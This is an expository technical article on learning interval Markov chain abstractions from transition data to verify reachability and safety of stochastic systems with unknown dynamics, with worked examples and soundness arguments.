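# Interval Markov chain abstractions learned from data: verifying stochastic systems whose dynamics are unknown

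## Background: the question, the system and the finite model

An interval Markov chain abstraction is a finite model of a noisy system whose state varies continuously, such as a drone in gusty wind or the temperature of a heated room. The model divides the possible states into finitely many regions, called cells, and gives each ordered pair of cells a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the system moves from the first to the second in one time step. From these bounds, a computer can derive a range for the probability of a longer-run event, such as the drone reaching its landing pad before it touches a wall. The technique comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems instead of testing for them. Older forms of the technique start from the system's equations, while the learned form starts from a list of observed transitions, each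 recording the system's state at one time step and the next.

Recent work mostly uses such a list to give the same kind of guarantee about the probability of reaching a goal or avoiding a danger. In *DARSY*, a paper on a software tool for this task, Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) look for a number λ such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the random draw of the dataset, the system succeeds with probability at least λ. Since λ = 0 always meets this condition, the aim is to make λ as high as the data allow.

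In their survey of the field, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two probabilities in that sentence. Suppose λ = 0.9 and β = 0.01. The system may still fail on as many as one run in ten because the wind is random. Separately, there is at most a 1% chance that the dataset was unlucky and the figure of 0.9 is wrong.

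### The system and its transition kernel

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x(k) is a list of n real numbers (a position and a speed, for example), and it changes by the rule

x(k+1) = f(x(k), η(k)).

Here η(k) is noise, drawn at each step from the same distribution and independently of everything that came before. Neither f nor the distribution of η is known. The data are pairs (x, x⁺) of a state and its successor, and do not include the noise value that produced the successor. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) emphasize this in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, because closely related earlier methods needed samples of the noise, or of the dynamics without noise, which are hard to obtain when the dynamics are unknown. Their method does need one piece of outside knowledge, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of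 f. This constant limits how far apart two successors can be under the same noise, relative to the distance between their starting states. Without some assumption of this kind, finitely many samples would not constrain f between the sampled states.

For questions about probability, f matters only through the transition kernel

T(B | x) = probability that f(x, η) lies in B,

the chance that the next state falls in the set B when the current state is x. The kernel also fixes the probabilities of whole trajectories, including infinitely long ones. A small example will be useful below. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1, let the rule be x(k+1) = x(k)/2 + η(k), and let η be uniform between 0 and 1/2. The next state lands in the upper half, [1/2, 1], when η is at least 1/2 − x/2. Those values of η fill a stretch of length x/2 out of a range of length 1/2, so T([1/2, 1] | x) = x.

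Many systems also take a control input u(k), and the rule becomes x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), η(k)). Once a controller u = π(x) is fixed, the input drops out and the first rule applies again, with a new f that contains the controller. The method works the same way whether π is a simple formula or a neural network with millions of weights. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, cite black-box controllers as one reason for wanting verification without equations. However, if a network has internal memory, the next state depends on more than x(k), so the memory has to count as part of the state. The Lipschitz bound must also cover the combined system. If f has constants L_X for the state and L_U for the input, and the controller has constant L_π, the combined constant can be as large as L_X + L_U·L_π, which may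 be too large to be of much use for a steep network.

### Goals, dangers and deadlines

Reachability is the property of entering a goal set G at some time. Reach-avoid is the property of entering G without first entering an unsafe set U, meaning that there is a step k with x(k) in G and x(j) outside U for every j up to k. A bounded horizon limits k to at most a fixed number h, while an unbounded horizon allows any finite k. Dutreix and Coogan give an example of each horizon in *Efficient Verification for Stochastic Mixed Monotone Systems*: whether the system eventually reaches its goal with probability at least 98% (unbounded), and whether the probability of entering an undesirable state within the next five steps is below 1% (bounded).

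The probability of staying out of U for h steps is one minus the probability of reaching it within h steps, so safety reduces to reachability. Tasks in stages (collect the parcel, then go to the depot, never cross the road) also reduce to reachability, on a larger model whose states include the current stage.

### Reachability in a finite chain

A finite Markov chain consists of finitely many states and, for each pair of them, a number P(s, s′), the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The numbers leaving each state add up to one, and the next state depends only on the current one. For chains like this the reachability question is easy. Write p(s) for the probability of reaching the goal from s while avoiding the unsafe states. Then p is 1 at a goal state and 0 at an unsafe state, and everywhere else

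p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over all s′,

since after one step the system is in some s′ and its prospects are whatever they are from there.

Take a delivery robot with four states: far from its charging dock, near it, docked, and fallen down the stairs. From "far" it moves to "near" with probability 0.8 and falls with probability 0.2. From "near" it docks with probability 0.5 and drifts back to "far" with probability 0.5. The equations are

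p(far) = 0.8 · p(near)

p(near) = 0.5 · p(far) + 0.5

and substituting the first into the second gives p(near) = 5/6 and p(far) = 2/3. One technicality matters for larger chains. A state that the system can never leave, and that is not the goal, satisfies its own equation p = p with any number whatever, so the equations alone do not settle its value. The right solution is the smallest non-negative one, which assigns zero to every state with no route to the goal.

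With a bounded horizon, the equations become a recursion. With no steps left, p is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Each additional step applies the sum above once more. Starting from "far", the robot docks within two steps with probability 0.4, within four with 0.56, within six with 0.624 and within ten with about 0.66. These probabilities approach 2/3 from below as the horizon grows.

The robot example has so far been a verification problem, which means computing the probability for a system whose behaviour is fixed. Synthesis instead looks for a controller that makes the probability high. The finite model then becomes a Markov decision process, a chain with a choice of actions in each state, and the equation for the best achievable probability takes a maximum over actions on its right-hand side. For example, suppose the robot can also move cautiously when it is far away, staying put with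 probability 0.55, getting near with probability 0.4 and falling with probability 0.05. If it always moves cautiously from "far", the solution rises to p(far) = 0.8 and p(near) = 0.9. With only two steps left, however, the cautious move from "far" leads to docking with probability 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary move. The best action can therefore depend on the deadline, so a controller for a bounded horizon may need to track how many steps remain.

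Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015) pose the two problems together in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. They also define verification for a system whose controller has not yet been chosen, requiring the property to hold under every possible policy.

### Why cells, and why one number per pair is not enough

The continuous system obeys the same recursion as the chain, with an integral against the kernel in place of the sum. Soudjani and Abate's *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and the Verification* gives this recursion for safety over a bounded horizon and notes that an explicit solution is generally not available. The unknown is a function on a continuum of states, and each step of the recursion requires an integral at every state. Partitioning a region of the state space into cells replaces this function with a finite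 list of numbers, one for each cell and one for a sink state that represents everything outside the region.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Twenty divisions per axis give 400 cells in two dimensions, 8,000 in three and 160,000 in four, and the four-dimensional case has over 25 billion pairs of cells. This growth is the main reason that the method has mostly been applied to systems with few dimensions and that a rival family of techniques avoids partitions. Those techniques look for a barrier certificate, a single function of the state whose limited expected growth bounds the probability of entering the unsafe set.

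The second difficulty with cells is that the probability of moving from one to another depends on the starting state within the cell, so no single number is correct and the abstraction uses intervals instead. In the small example above, if the states are split into a lower half and an upper half, the probability of moving from a state x in the lower cell to the upper cell is x, which can be anything between 0 and 1/2. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) notes that a cell contains uncountably many starting states, and gives each pair of cells the range between the minimum and the maximum of the kernel over the starting cell.

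Averaging over the cell does not solve the problem, because the average depends on how the system reached the cell. If the previous state was 0, the system is now equally likely to be anywhere in the lower cell, and its chance of moving up next is 0.25 on average. If the previous state was 0.9 and the system still landed in the lower cell, it must be between 0.45 and 0.5, and the average chance is 0.475, nearly twice as high. The sequence of cells is therefore not a Markov chain, even though the sequence of states is. Smaller cells narrow the range of probabilities, since in this example a cell of width w gives a range of width w, but no finite partition eliminates the range. All of this would hold even if f were known exactly. Learning from data widens the ranges further, because a finite sample gives only a confidence interval for each probability.

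### From grids to learned intervals

The grid methods of the early 2010s assigned a single transition probability to each pair of cells and bounded the resulting error separately. Soudjani and Abate pick a representative point in each cell, compute the transition probabilities from that point, and solve the resulting ordinary Markov chain. They prove that the chain's safety probability differs from the true one by at most N·K·δ. Here N is the number of steps, δ is the largest cell diameter, and K is the volume of the safe set times a constant that measures how fast the transition density changes with the starting state. *FAUST²* (Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) turned the approach into a tool that lets the user set the largest acceptable error.

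The factor N makes the bound loose over long horizons. With K = 2, cells of diameter 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound equals 1, so it gives no information about a probability. Reducing it to 0.05 requires cells twenty times finer, or 8,000 times as many cells in three dimensions, and no cell size is small enough for an unbounded horizon. Soudjani and Abate tighten the bound with local constants and a grid that adapts to the dynamics, but it still grows with N.

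Interval abstractions include the variation within a cell in the model, as ranges of transition probabilities, so later computation can account for it state by state. Lahijanian and colleagues did this for systems with known dynamics and known noise. Their algorithm sorts the initial states into those that definitely, possibly or never satisfy the property, then splits the cells responsible for the widest ranges. Computing the ranges took a lot of computation, because in general it requires a search over every starting cell with an integral at each point. In 2018 Dutreix and Coogan avoided most of this computation for mixed monotone systems, in which the update rule splits, roughly, into an increasing and a decreasing part. Evaluating the split rule twice gives bounds that enclose all successors of a rectangular cell before noise. If the noise is additive, symmetric and single-peaked, each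 probability bound then needs only one simple integral per dimension. For linear systems, Cauchi and colleagues computed the ranges exactly by convex optimisation. They reported abstraction errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier abstraction methods, and handled models with more than ten continuous variables.

Learned versions began in 2020 with Jackson and colleagues, whose method was, to their knowledge, the first abstraction-based verification that did not assume known dynamics. They fitted f by Gaussian process regression, which estimates a function and measures the uncertainty of the estimate at every point, and turned the fit's error bounds into transition intervals. That paper covered safety over finite or infinite horizons. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (2022) extended the approach to properties in temporal logic,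 the formal language for staged tasks like the parcel errand. In 2025, Nazeri and colleagues bounded the probabilities by counting observed transitions, without fitting a model, and their method covers both finite and infinite horizons.

Zhang and Soudjani (2026), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate both the density of the kernel and the Lipschitz constant from data, so the user need not supply the constant. Their guarantees are asymptotic, with errors that shrink like n^(−1/(3+d)) for n samples in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times the data in two dimensions and 128 times in four. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, save data and memory by learning the transition probabilities one coordinate at a time, provided the noise acts on each coordinate independently.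 According to Badings and colleagues, no general-purpose tool did any of this before DARSY. Predecessors such as FAUST² all required an explicit model.

In a July 2026 survey, Samari and colleagues count a few hundred articles on data-driven formal methods and find the literature considerably richer for deterministic systems than for stochastic ones. They divide the methods into indirect ones, which first fit a model of the dynamics, as Jackson and colleagues did, and direct ones, which derive guarantees from data without such a model. They note that most methods still rest on substantial assumptions: full observation of the state, noise that is independent from step to step, and often a known Lipschitz constant. Many also need independent samples from many separate starts, which are slow and costly to collect on a physical machine, so Samari and colleagues consider these methods suited mainly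 to simulators. DARSY also requires a simulator that the user can reset at will. A guarantee derived from simulated transitions applies to the physical machine only as far as the simulator is faithful to it.

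## Interval Markov chains and how they are read

Formally, an interval Markov chain consists of a finite set S of states (in an abstraction, the cells and the sink state) and, for each ordered pair of states, two numbers between 0 and 1, P_low(s, s′) and P_up(s, s′), which bound the probability of moving from s to s′. The bounds must leave room for at least one probability distribution in every state. They do so exactly when P_low(s, s′) ≤ P_up(s, s′) for every pair and, for every s,

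Σ P_low(s, s′) ≤ 1 ≤ Σ P_up(s, s′), summed over all s′.

A probability distribution can fit a state's intervals only if the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. When both hold, one can find a distribution by starting from the lower bounds and raising the probabilities towards the upper bounds until they total 1. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) imposes the same condition on interval Markov decision processes, which add control inputs and have a separate row of intervals for each state and action. An interval Markov chain is the case with a single action.

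The set of distributions that fit the bounds in state s, written Δ(s), is a polytope, a flat-sided body made up of the points in the box of intervals whose coordinates add up to 1. Two numbers per successor are enough to describe it, but it can have very many corners. Suppose a state has 21 successors, each with the interval [1/42, 3/42]. At a corner of Δ(s), ten successors have probability 1/42, ten have 3/42 and the remaining one has 2/42, so there are 3,879,876 corners. Bahmani and colleagues point out that the number of corners can grow exponentially, so practical algorithms find the worst corner by sorting the successors instead of listing all the corners.

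### Bounds that no distribution attains

The intervals in a row can satisfy the sum condition and still contain impossible values. Suppose that, near its dock, the delivery robot docks with probability in [0.3, 0.8], drifts away with probability in [0.25, 0.4] and falls with probability in [0, 0.1]. The probability of docking is at most 0.75, because drifting has probability at least 0.25. It is at least 0.5, because drifting and falling together have probability at most 0.5.

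In general, the attainable bounds for a successor s′ are

upper: the smaller of P_up(s, s′) and 1 − (the sum of the other lower bounds),

lower: the larger of P_low(s, s′) and 1 − (the sum of the other upper bounds).

Each of these values occurs in some distribution, because the remaining probability can always be divided among the other successors within their bounds, so one pass over the original numbers is enough. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) credits the procedure to Hartfiel, who proved that the tightened intervals contain exactly the same distributions as the originals.

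Tightening therefore doesn't change a worst case taken over all of Δ(s), but it matters to anyone who reads the bounds one at a time, particularly to check whether a transition could be absent. For example, if a state has two successors, each with the interval [0, 0.6], both intervals tighten to [0.4, 0.6]. Neither transition can have probability zero, even though both original lower bounds are zero.

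Some definitions exclude transitions whose probability may or may not be zero. *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (2024) says it is standard to assume that a transition's lower bound is zero only if its upper bound is also zero. Bahmani and colleagues call a model stable if it meets this condition and unstable otherwise. The abstractions that Nazeri and colleagues learned in 2025 from transitions alone can be unstable, so it may be uncertain which cells the system can reach.

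### The adversary

An interval Markov chain does not yet assign a probability to an event such as docking, because the transition probabilities are still open. The usual device for closing them is an adversary. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, define it as a function that takes the path so far and returns a distribution from Δ(s), where s is the path's last state. The next state is then a random draw from that distribution. Under a given adversary A, every event has an ordinary probability, and the two numbers of interest are

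worst-case probability from s = the infimum over all A of Pr_A(the property holds, starting from s),

best-case probability from s = the supremum of the same quantity.

Suppose the robot moves from "far" to "near" with probability in [0.7, 0.9] and otherwise falls, and from "near" it docks with probability in [0.4, 0.6] and otherwise drifts back to "far". The worst adversary picks 0.7 and 0.4, so p(far) = 0.7 · p(near) and p(near) = 0.4 + 0.6 · p(far), which give p(far) ≈ 0.48. The best adversary picks 0.9 and 0.6, which raises p(far) to about 0.84. At the midpoints, 0.8 and 0.5, p(far) is 2/3. An uncertainty of 0.1 either way in each transition produces a range more than 0.35 wide because the robot can pass through both states several times before it docks.

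When the system has control inputs, the controller chooses an action and the adversary then chooses a distribution for that action. The guaranteed probability is the supremum of the worst-case probability over all controllers. Bahmani and colleagues call the adversary "nature", while Nazeri and colleagues call it an environment strategy.

### One unknown chain, or a new choice at every visit

The definition above lets the adversary choose different probabilities each time the chain returns to a state. The intervals can also be read as describing probabilities that are unknown but fixed. A coin whose probability of heads lies in [0.4, 0.6] illustrates the difference. As an interval Markov chain, it has two states, "heads up" and "tails up", with the interval [0.4, 0.6] on every transition. The coin starts heads up, and the event of interest is that the next two tosses give heads, then tails.

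On the fixed reading, the coin has a single bias p. Both tosses start from the heads-up state, so the event has probability p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.24 at either end of the interval to 0.25 in the middle. On the varying reading, the adversary picks a bias p₁ for the first toss and p₂ for the second, so the probability is p₁(1 − p₂). This ranges over [0.16, 0.36], which is twenty times as wide as the range on the fixed reading.

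Sen and colleagues call the fixed reading an uncertain Markov chain and the varying reading an interval Markov decision process. The second name is confusing because most recent work uses it for the model with actions. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, use the clearer names "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step". Since an adversary can repeat its choices, the range under the varying reading always contains the range under the fixed one. A lower bound computed under the varying reading therefore also holds for a system whose probabilities never change, though it may be lower than necessary.

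A third reading lies between these two. Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, lists all three: one constant matrix of transition probabilities, a matrix that may change with time, and a choice that may depend on the whole path. Each family of processes is strictly larger than the one before. The last two give different maximum probabilities that the coin's third toss matches its first. An adversary with access to the path can favour whichever face came up first, which makes the probability of a match 0.6. If the bias can depend only on the time and the face now showing, the bias of the third toss cannot depend directly on the first, and the probability of a match is at most 0.52.

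The readings can also give different results when there is a deadline. Suppose a waiting robot, at each step, keeps waiting with probability exactly 0.5 or sets off by a shortcut or a detour, each with probability in [0, 0.5]. The shortcut takes one more step and ends at the dock or in a fall with equal probability. The detour takes two more steps and always ends at the dock. With three steps in all, the robot can reach the dock by the detour only if it sets off at the first step. The worst adversary therefore uses the shortcut at the first step and the detour at the second, when the detour is too slow, which no constant choice can do.

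| Event | Constant probabilities | Probabilities change with time | Probabilities depend on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: heads, then tails | 0.24 to 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| Coin: third toss matches first | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Waiting robot docks within three steps | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.625 | 0.25 to 0.625 |
| Waiting robot docks eventually | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

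### Why unbounded reachability is an exception

Without a deadline the readings agree, as in the last row of the table. When the chain returns to a state, the remaining task is the same as on the first visit, so a distribution that was worst then is still worst, and an adversary gains nothing by switching to another. The worst distribution can change if there is a deadline, because less time remains on the second visit. It can also change with "heads, then tails", because after the first toss the task changes from getting heads to getting tails.

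*Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) proves this intuition. For the worst case, the calculation starts with the value 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly replaces the value of every other state s with the lowest average of the current values that Δ(s) allows. The values rise towards a limit p*. No adversary can push the probability of reaching the goal below p*, even if its choices depend on the path so far, because the values after n rounds are a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal within n steps. In each state, some distribution attains the lowest average of the limit values, and these distributions together form the transition matrix of an ordinary Markov chain. p* solves the reachability equations of this chain, and the chain's true reachability probability is their smallest non-negative solution, so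 it cannot exceed p*. Since it cannot be below p* either, this one constant chain attains the worst case.

Krak and colleagues call the proof for the best case "far more tedious". The difficulty is that a distribution can attain the highest average in the limit and still never lead to the goal. For example, if a state can move to the goal or stay put, each with probability in [0, 1], its best-case probability of reaching the goal is 1. Staying put for ever gives the equation p = p, which the value 1 satisfies, but the goal is never reached. Bart and colleagues had proved the agreement for interval Markov chains two years earlier. From any process that fits the intervals, they construct two chains on the original states, one with a reachability probability no higher than that of the process and one with a probability no lower.

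The fixed and varying readings agree only on the chain where the goal is a set of states. "Heads, then tails" can be treated as a task in stages, which turns it into reachability on a larger chain. That chain has two copies of the heads-up state, one for each stage, and their biases can differ. The fixed reading of the larger chain therefore gives [0.16, 0.36], the same range that the varying reading gives for the original coin.

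The two readings can give different results after a single toss if a requirement combines several conditions. Consider the requirement "the next toss is heads with probability at least 0.5, or it is tails with probability at least 0.5". Every coin with a fixed bias meets it. Under the varying reading, Sen and colleagues check each half separately against all adversaries, and both halves fail. They also proved that checking under the fixed reading is NP-hard for the branching-time logic PCTL, which can express such requirements. The constraints in that check multiply unknown transition probabilities by unknown probabilities of success.

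### Which reading the first papers used

Later authors disagree about which reading the early literature uses. Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, labelled transitions with sets of allowed probabilities, so that one diagram could specify many processes. Sen and colleagues classify this as the fixed reading, and Bart and colleagues as the varying one. Both classifications have some basis. A process that satisfies such a specification is a single chain with definite probabilities, as in the fixed reading. But it may have more states than the specification, and several of them can correspond to the same specified state with different transition probabilities, so the probabilities can change from one visit to that state to the next, as in the varying reading.

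*Interval-Valued Finite Markov Chains* (Kozine and Utkin, 2002) uses intervals because exact probabilities are often unavailable when the evidence consists of expert judgement or patchy data. Sen and colleagues interpret its transition matrix as one that may change at each step, whereas Škulj's earlier *Finite Discrete Time Markov Chains with Interval Probabilities* describes it as constant but unknown. The confusion probably comes from Kozine and Utkin's algorithm, which carries the bounds forward one step at a time. The resulting bounds are exact if the matrix may change at each step, but can be too wide from the second step on if it is constant.

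The choice of reading is more settled for abstractions of continuous systems. Dutreix and Coogan adopt the varying reading in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) to account for variation within each cell.

### Independence between states

The worst-case proof built a matrix by choosing a distribution for each state independently. This is valid only if every combination of rows is allowed, a condition called rectangularity in operations research and "separately specified rows" in work on imprecise probability. Intervals satisfy it because each bound applies to a single transition. In the version with actions, the rows for different actions in the same state can also be chosen independently.

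Rectangularity splits the search for the worst case into a small problem for each state and action. In 2005 Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that this property makes dynamic programming work for whole sets of Markov decision processes, where each update minimises over the allowed distributions.

Rectangularity loses any knowledge that ties the states together. If the coin starts tails up instead of heads up, the first toss uses the tails-up row and the second uses the heads-up row. Even on the fixed reading, the probability of "heads, then tails" ranges over [0.16, 0.36], because the model cannot represent the fact that both rows describe the same coin.

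Physical systems have many such ties. Suppose that a drone must fly east through one cell and then west through another, in a steady wind of unknown strength. A stronger wind helps more on one leg and hinders more on the other, so the chances of getting through are 0.8 + w and 0.9 − w, for some w between 0 and 0.1. The chance of completing both legs therefore varies only between 0.72 and 0.7225. An interval model records [0.8, 0.9] for each leg, which gives a range of [0.64, 0.81] for both. Its worst case is a wind that blows against the drone on both legs, which a steady wind cannot do. The lower bound of 0.64 is valid but loose, because the true chance is at least 0.72.

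### Related models

Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model with actions and with bounds on both transition probabilities and rewards. They define it as a set of exact Markov decision processes that share the same states and actions. One proposed use is merging many detailed states into one, with bounds that cover the differences among them. An abstraction into cells does the same with continuous states. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents the model as an efficiently solvable special case of an older class, Markov decision processes with imprecise parameters. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, which belongs to that older work, allows any finite list of linear inequalities to define the allowed distributions and recommends this form for statistical confidence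 limits. Interval bounds are linear inequalities that each involve only one probability.

Robust Markov decision processes, the general class, allow other sets of distributions, which can be tighter for the same data. Suppose four successors each have an estimated probability of 0.25. One model allows every distribution reached by moving at most 0.1 of the total probability away from this estimate. Each probability then lies in [0.15, 0.35]. An interval model with the same four ranges also allows the first two successors to lose 0.1 each, which moves 0.2 in total. The chance of landing in one of those two can then fall to 0.3, compared with 0.4 in the first model. Factored models, such as that of Nazeri and colleagues, build the set from separate intervals for each coordinate of the state.

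Parametric Markov chains can express dependencies between transition probabilities that intervals lose, because they write these probabilities as formulas in shared parameters. If p is the probability of heads in both rows of the coin chain and lies in [0.4, 0.6], then the probability of "heads, then tails" has the range [0.24, 0.25] from either starting state. Bart and colleagues show that neither interval chains nor parametric chains can express everything the other can, since their parametric chains cannot express inequalities between probabilities. They also study a combined model whose interval endpoints may contain parameters. Tools for parametric chains typically compute the reachability probability as a ratio of polynomials in the parameters, which in practice limits them to few parameters, while a learned abstraction with 400 cells can have 160,000 unknown transition probabilities.

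Imprecise Markov chains generalise interval chains by allowing each state to have any closed convex set of distributions. An interval chain is the special case in which bounds on the probabilities of individual successors define the set. Specialists call the path-dependent reading "epistemic irrelevance". *A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) emphasises that such a model includes processes whose next step depends on their past, as well as Markov chains. According to *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021), the path-dependent reading is the only one of the three that can represent doubt about the Markov assumption itself. Abstractions need to allow for dependence on the past because a sequence of cells is generally not a Markov chain.

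## Why a bound on the finite model holds for the real system

An interval Markov chain constrains single steps, but a guarantee such as "the drone lands safely with probability at least 0.9" concerns whole trajectories. A condition on single steps is still enough for the guarantee to hold for the real system if the adversary can choose transition probabilities based on the path so far and the cells align with the goal and the unsafe set.

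### The containment condition

Write T(s′ | x) for the probability that the real system, now in state x, is in cell s′ at the next step. An interval Markov chain is a correct abstraction if, for every cell s and every state x in s, the true distribution over successor cells belongs to Δ(s), the set of distributions that the intervals allow. The true probabilities always add up to 1, so it is enough to check each pair of cells:

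P_low(s, s′) ≤ T(s′ | x) ≤ P_up(s, s′) for every x in s.

The narrowest intervals that pass this check are

P_low(s, s′) = the minimum of T(s′ | x) over all x in s,

P_up(s, s′) = the maximum of T(s′ | x) over all x in s.

Lahijanian and colleagues define their intervals by these two equations. Dutreix and Coogan require only that the lower end be no higher than the minimum and the upper end no lower than the maximum, and call the abstraction tight when both hold with equality. Widening an interval gives the adversary more distributions to choose from, which can lower the worst case but never raise it. Setting every interval to [0, 1] is therefore always correct but useless. The looser requirement matters for learning because a finite sample can be used to compute an interval that contains the true range, but not to determine the range exactly.

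### An example with a known model

Let the rule be x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), where w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and take the cell [0, 1). From a state x, the next state is normal with mean 0.5x, so it falls back into the cell with probability

Φ(2 − x) − Φ(−x),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Dutreix and Coogan prove a lemma that locates the extremes without a search. Symmetric, single-peaked noise puts the most probability on a target interval when its peak is as near as possible to the middle of the target, and the least when its peak is as far away as possible. Here the peak moves from 0 to 0.5 as x crosses the cell, and the middle of the target is 0.5. The probability is therefore lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.477, and approaches 0.683 as x approaches 1.

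| Starting cell | Probability of landing in [0, 1) |
|---|---|
| [0, 1) | 0.477 to 0.683 |
| [0, 0.5) | 0.477 to 0.625 |
| [0.5, 1) | 0.625 to 0.683 |

Halving the starting cell narrows the range but makes the model larger. An interval learned from samples for the undivided cell would have to contain all of [0.477, 0.683].

A model with this one cell and a sink state for everything else bounds the probability of staying in [0, 1) for two steps between 0.477² ≈ 0.228 and 0.683² ≈ 0.466. Integrating over the intermediate state gives the true probability, which is 0.277 from x = 0 and rises to 0.417 as the starting state approaches 1, so it stays within the bounds. A model that used only the midpoint of the cell would take 0.625 for each step and predict 0.390. This is well above the true 0.277 from x = 0, so without containment the computed number is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

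The bounds are loose partly because the adversary can choose transition distributions that no state of the system produces. From the same cell, the probability of landing below 0 ranges from 0.159 to 0.5, and the probability of landing at 1 or above ranges from 0.023 to 0.159. With a separate cell on each side, the intervals would allow the distribution 0.364 below, 0.477 inside and 0.159 above. No state in [0, 1) has this distribution, because the probability of landing inside is 0.477 only at x = 0, where the probability of landing above is 0.023.

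### How the adversary imitates the system

Suppose the real system starts at a state x(0) and has so far visited the cells s₀, s₁, …, s_k. An observer who knows x(0) and afterwards sees only the cells cannot tell exactly where in s_k the system is, but x(0) and the path determine the probability distribution of its position. Averaging T(s′ | x) over this distribution gives the probability that the next cell is s′, given the path.

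Each distribution in the average belongs to Δ(s_k) by the containment condition. Linear inequalities define Δ(s_k), and an average of distributions that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it, so the average belongs to Δ(s_k) too. The adversary may therefore choose the average.

Let A* be the adversary that makes this choice after every path. Under A*, the interval chain produces every finite path of cells with the same probability as the real system, since in both cases the path's probability is the product of the same conditional probabilities. The probabilities of finite paths determine the probability of every event that depends only on the cells visited, including the event of eventually reaching the goal. Some adversary thus gives exactly the real probability, and it follows that

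worst-case probability ≤ real probability ≤ best-case probability.

In the example, if the system starts at 0, A* keeps the chain in the cell with probability 0.477 at the first step and 0.580 at the second, and their product is the true probability, 0.277. If the system starts close to 1, the two probabilities are 0.683 and 0.611. The chance of staying changes between steps because staying in the cell at the first step gives information about where in the cell the system now is.

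For this reason, the argument fails if the intervals describe one fixed but unknown chain. Suppose the chain stays in [0, 1) with the same probability p at both of the first two steps. It then leaves at exactly the second step with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.217 and 0.250 for p in the allowed interval. The real probability is 0.200 from x = 0 and approaches 0.265 near x = 1, so both values fall outside this range. An adversary that can choose a different p at each step gives the range [0.151, 0.357], which contains both.

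When the model has several cells, the imitating adversary may also need to remember which cells came before. Badings and Abate (2025), in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, state the imitation argument for a very general class of systems and events, but their adversaries use only the time and the current state, which is not enough for some events, such as a coin's third toss matching its first. Reach-avoid bounds are unaffected because some adversary that uses only the time and the current cell attains the worst case.

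Reach-avoid properties also have a more direct proof, which works backwards from the deadline. Badings (2025) gives it in a doctoral thesis for finite models with exact transition probabilities, and it needs only a small change for intervals. Let V_j(x) be the real probability of success from state x with j steps left, and W_j(s) the worst-case probability from cell s. With no steps left, both are 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that W_j(s′) ≤ V_j(x′) whenever x′ lies in s′. For a state x in a cell s that is neither goal nor unsafe,

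V_{j+1}(x) = the average of V_j over the next state

≥ Σ T(s′ | x) · W_j(s′)

≥ the minimum of Σ γ(s′) · W_j(s′) over all γ in Δ(s)

= W_{j+1}(s).

The assumption about j steps lets us replace V_j by W_j, and containment lets us move to the minimum. The inequality therefore holds for every deadline. As the deadline grows, both sides rise to the probabilities of ever succeeding, so the inequality also holds without a deadline. This argument has no separate error term to add up over the steps, unlike those for the grid methods of the early 2010s.

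Researchers used the result for some time before anyone proved it in general. Meng and Liu (2022), in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems*, note that several earlier papers had asserted it without proof, and they consider the informal reasoning of Lahijanian and colleagues inaccurate. The difficulty is in going from single transitions to whole paths, because the sequence of cells is not a Markov chain. Meng and Liu prove the result for a broad class of properties that includes those in linear temporal logic. They also prove a kind of converse for known dynamics with Gaussian noise. However small a perturbation of the system is chosen, some interval chain has bounds that contain the true probability and are no wider than the range that perturbations of that size would produce. The bounds can therefore, in principle, be very tight when the model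 is known.

### Cells that respect the goal and the unsafe set

The imitation argument covers only events determined by the sequence of cells. Reaching the goal is such an event if every cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside the goal, and avoiding the unsafe set is such an event if the same holds for that set. Nazeri and colleagues call an abstraction with this property label-preserving, where a label is a tag such as "goal" or "unsafe" attached to a state. If the goal is [0, 0.5) but the model treats the whole cell [0, 1) as goal, the model gives a system starting at 0.8 probability 1 of reaching the goal, even though the real system may never reach it.

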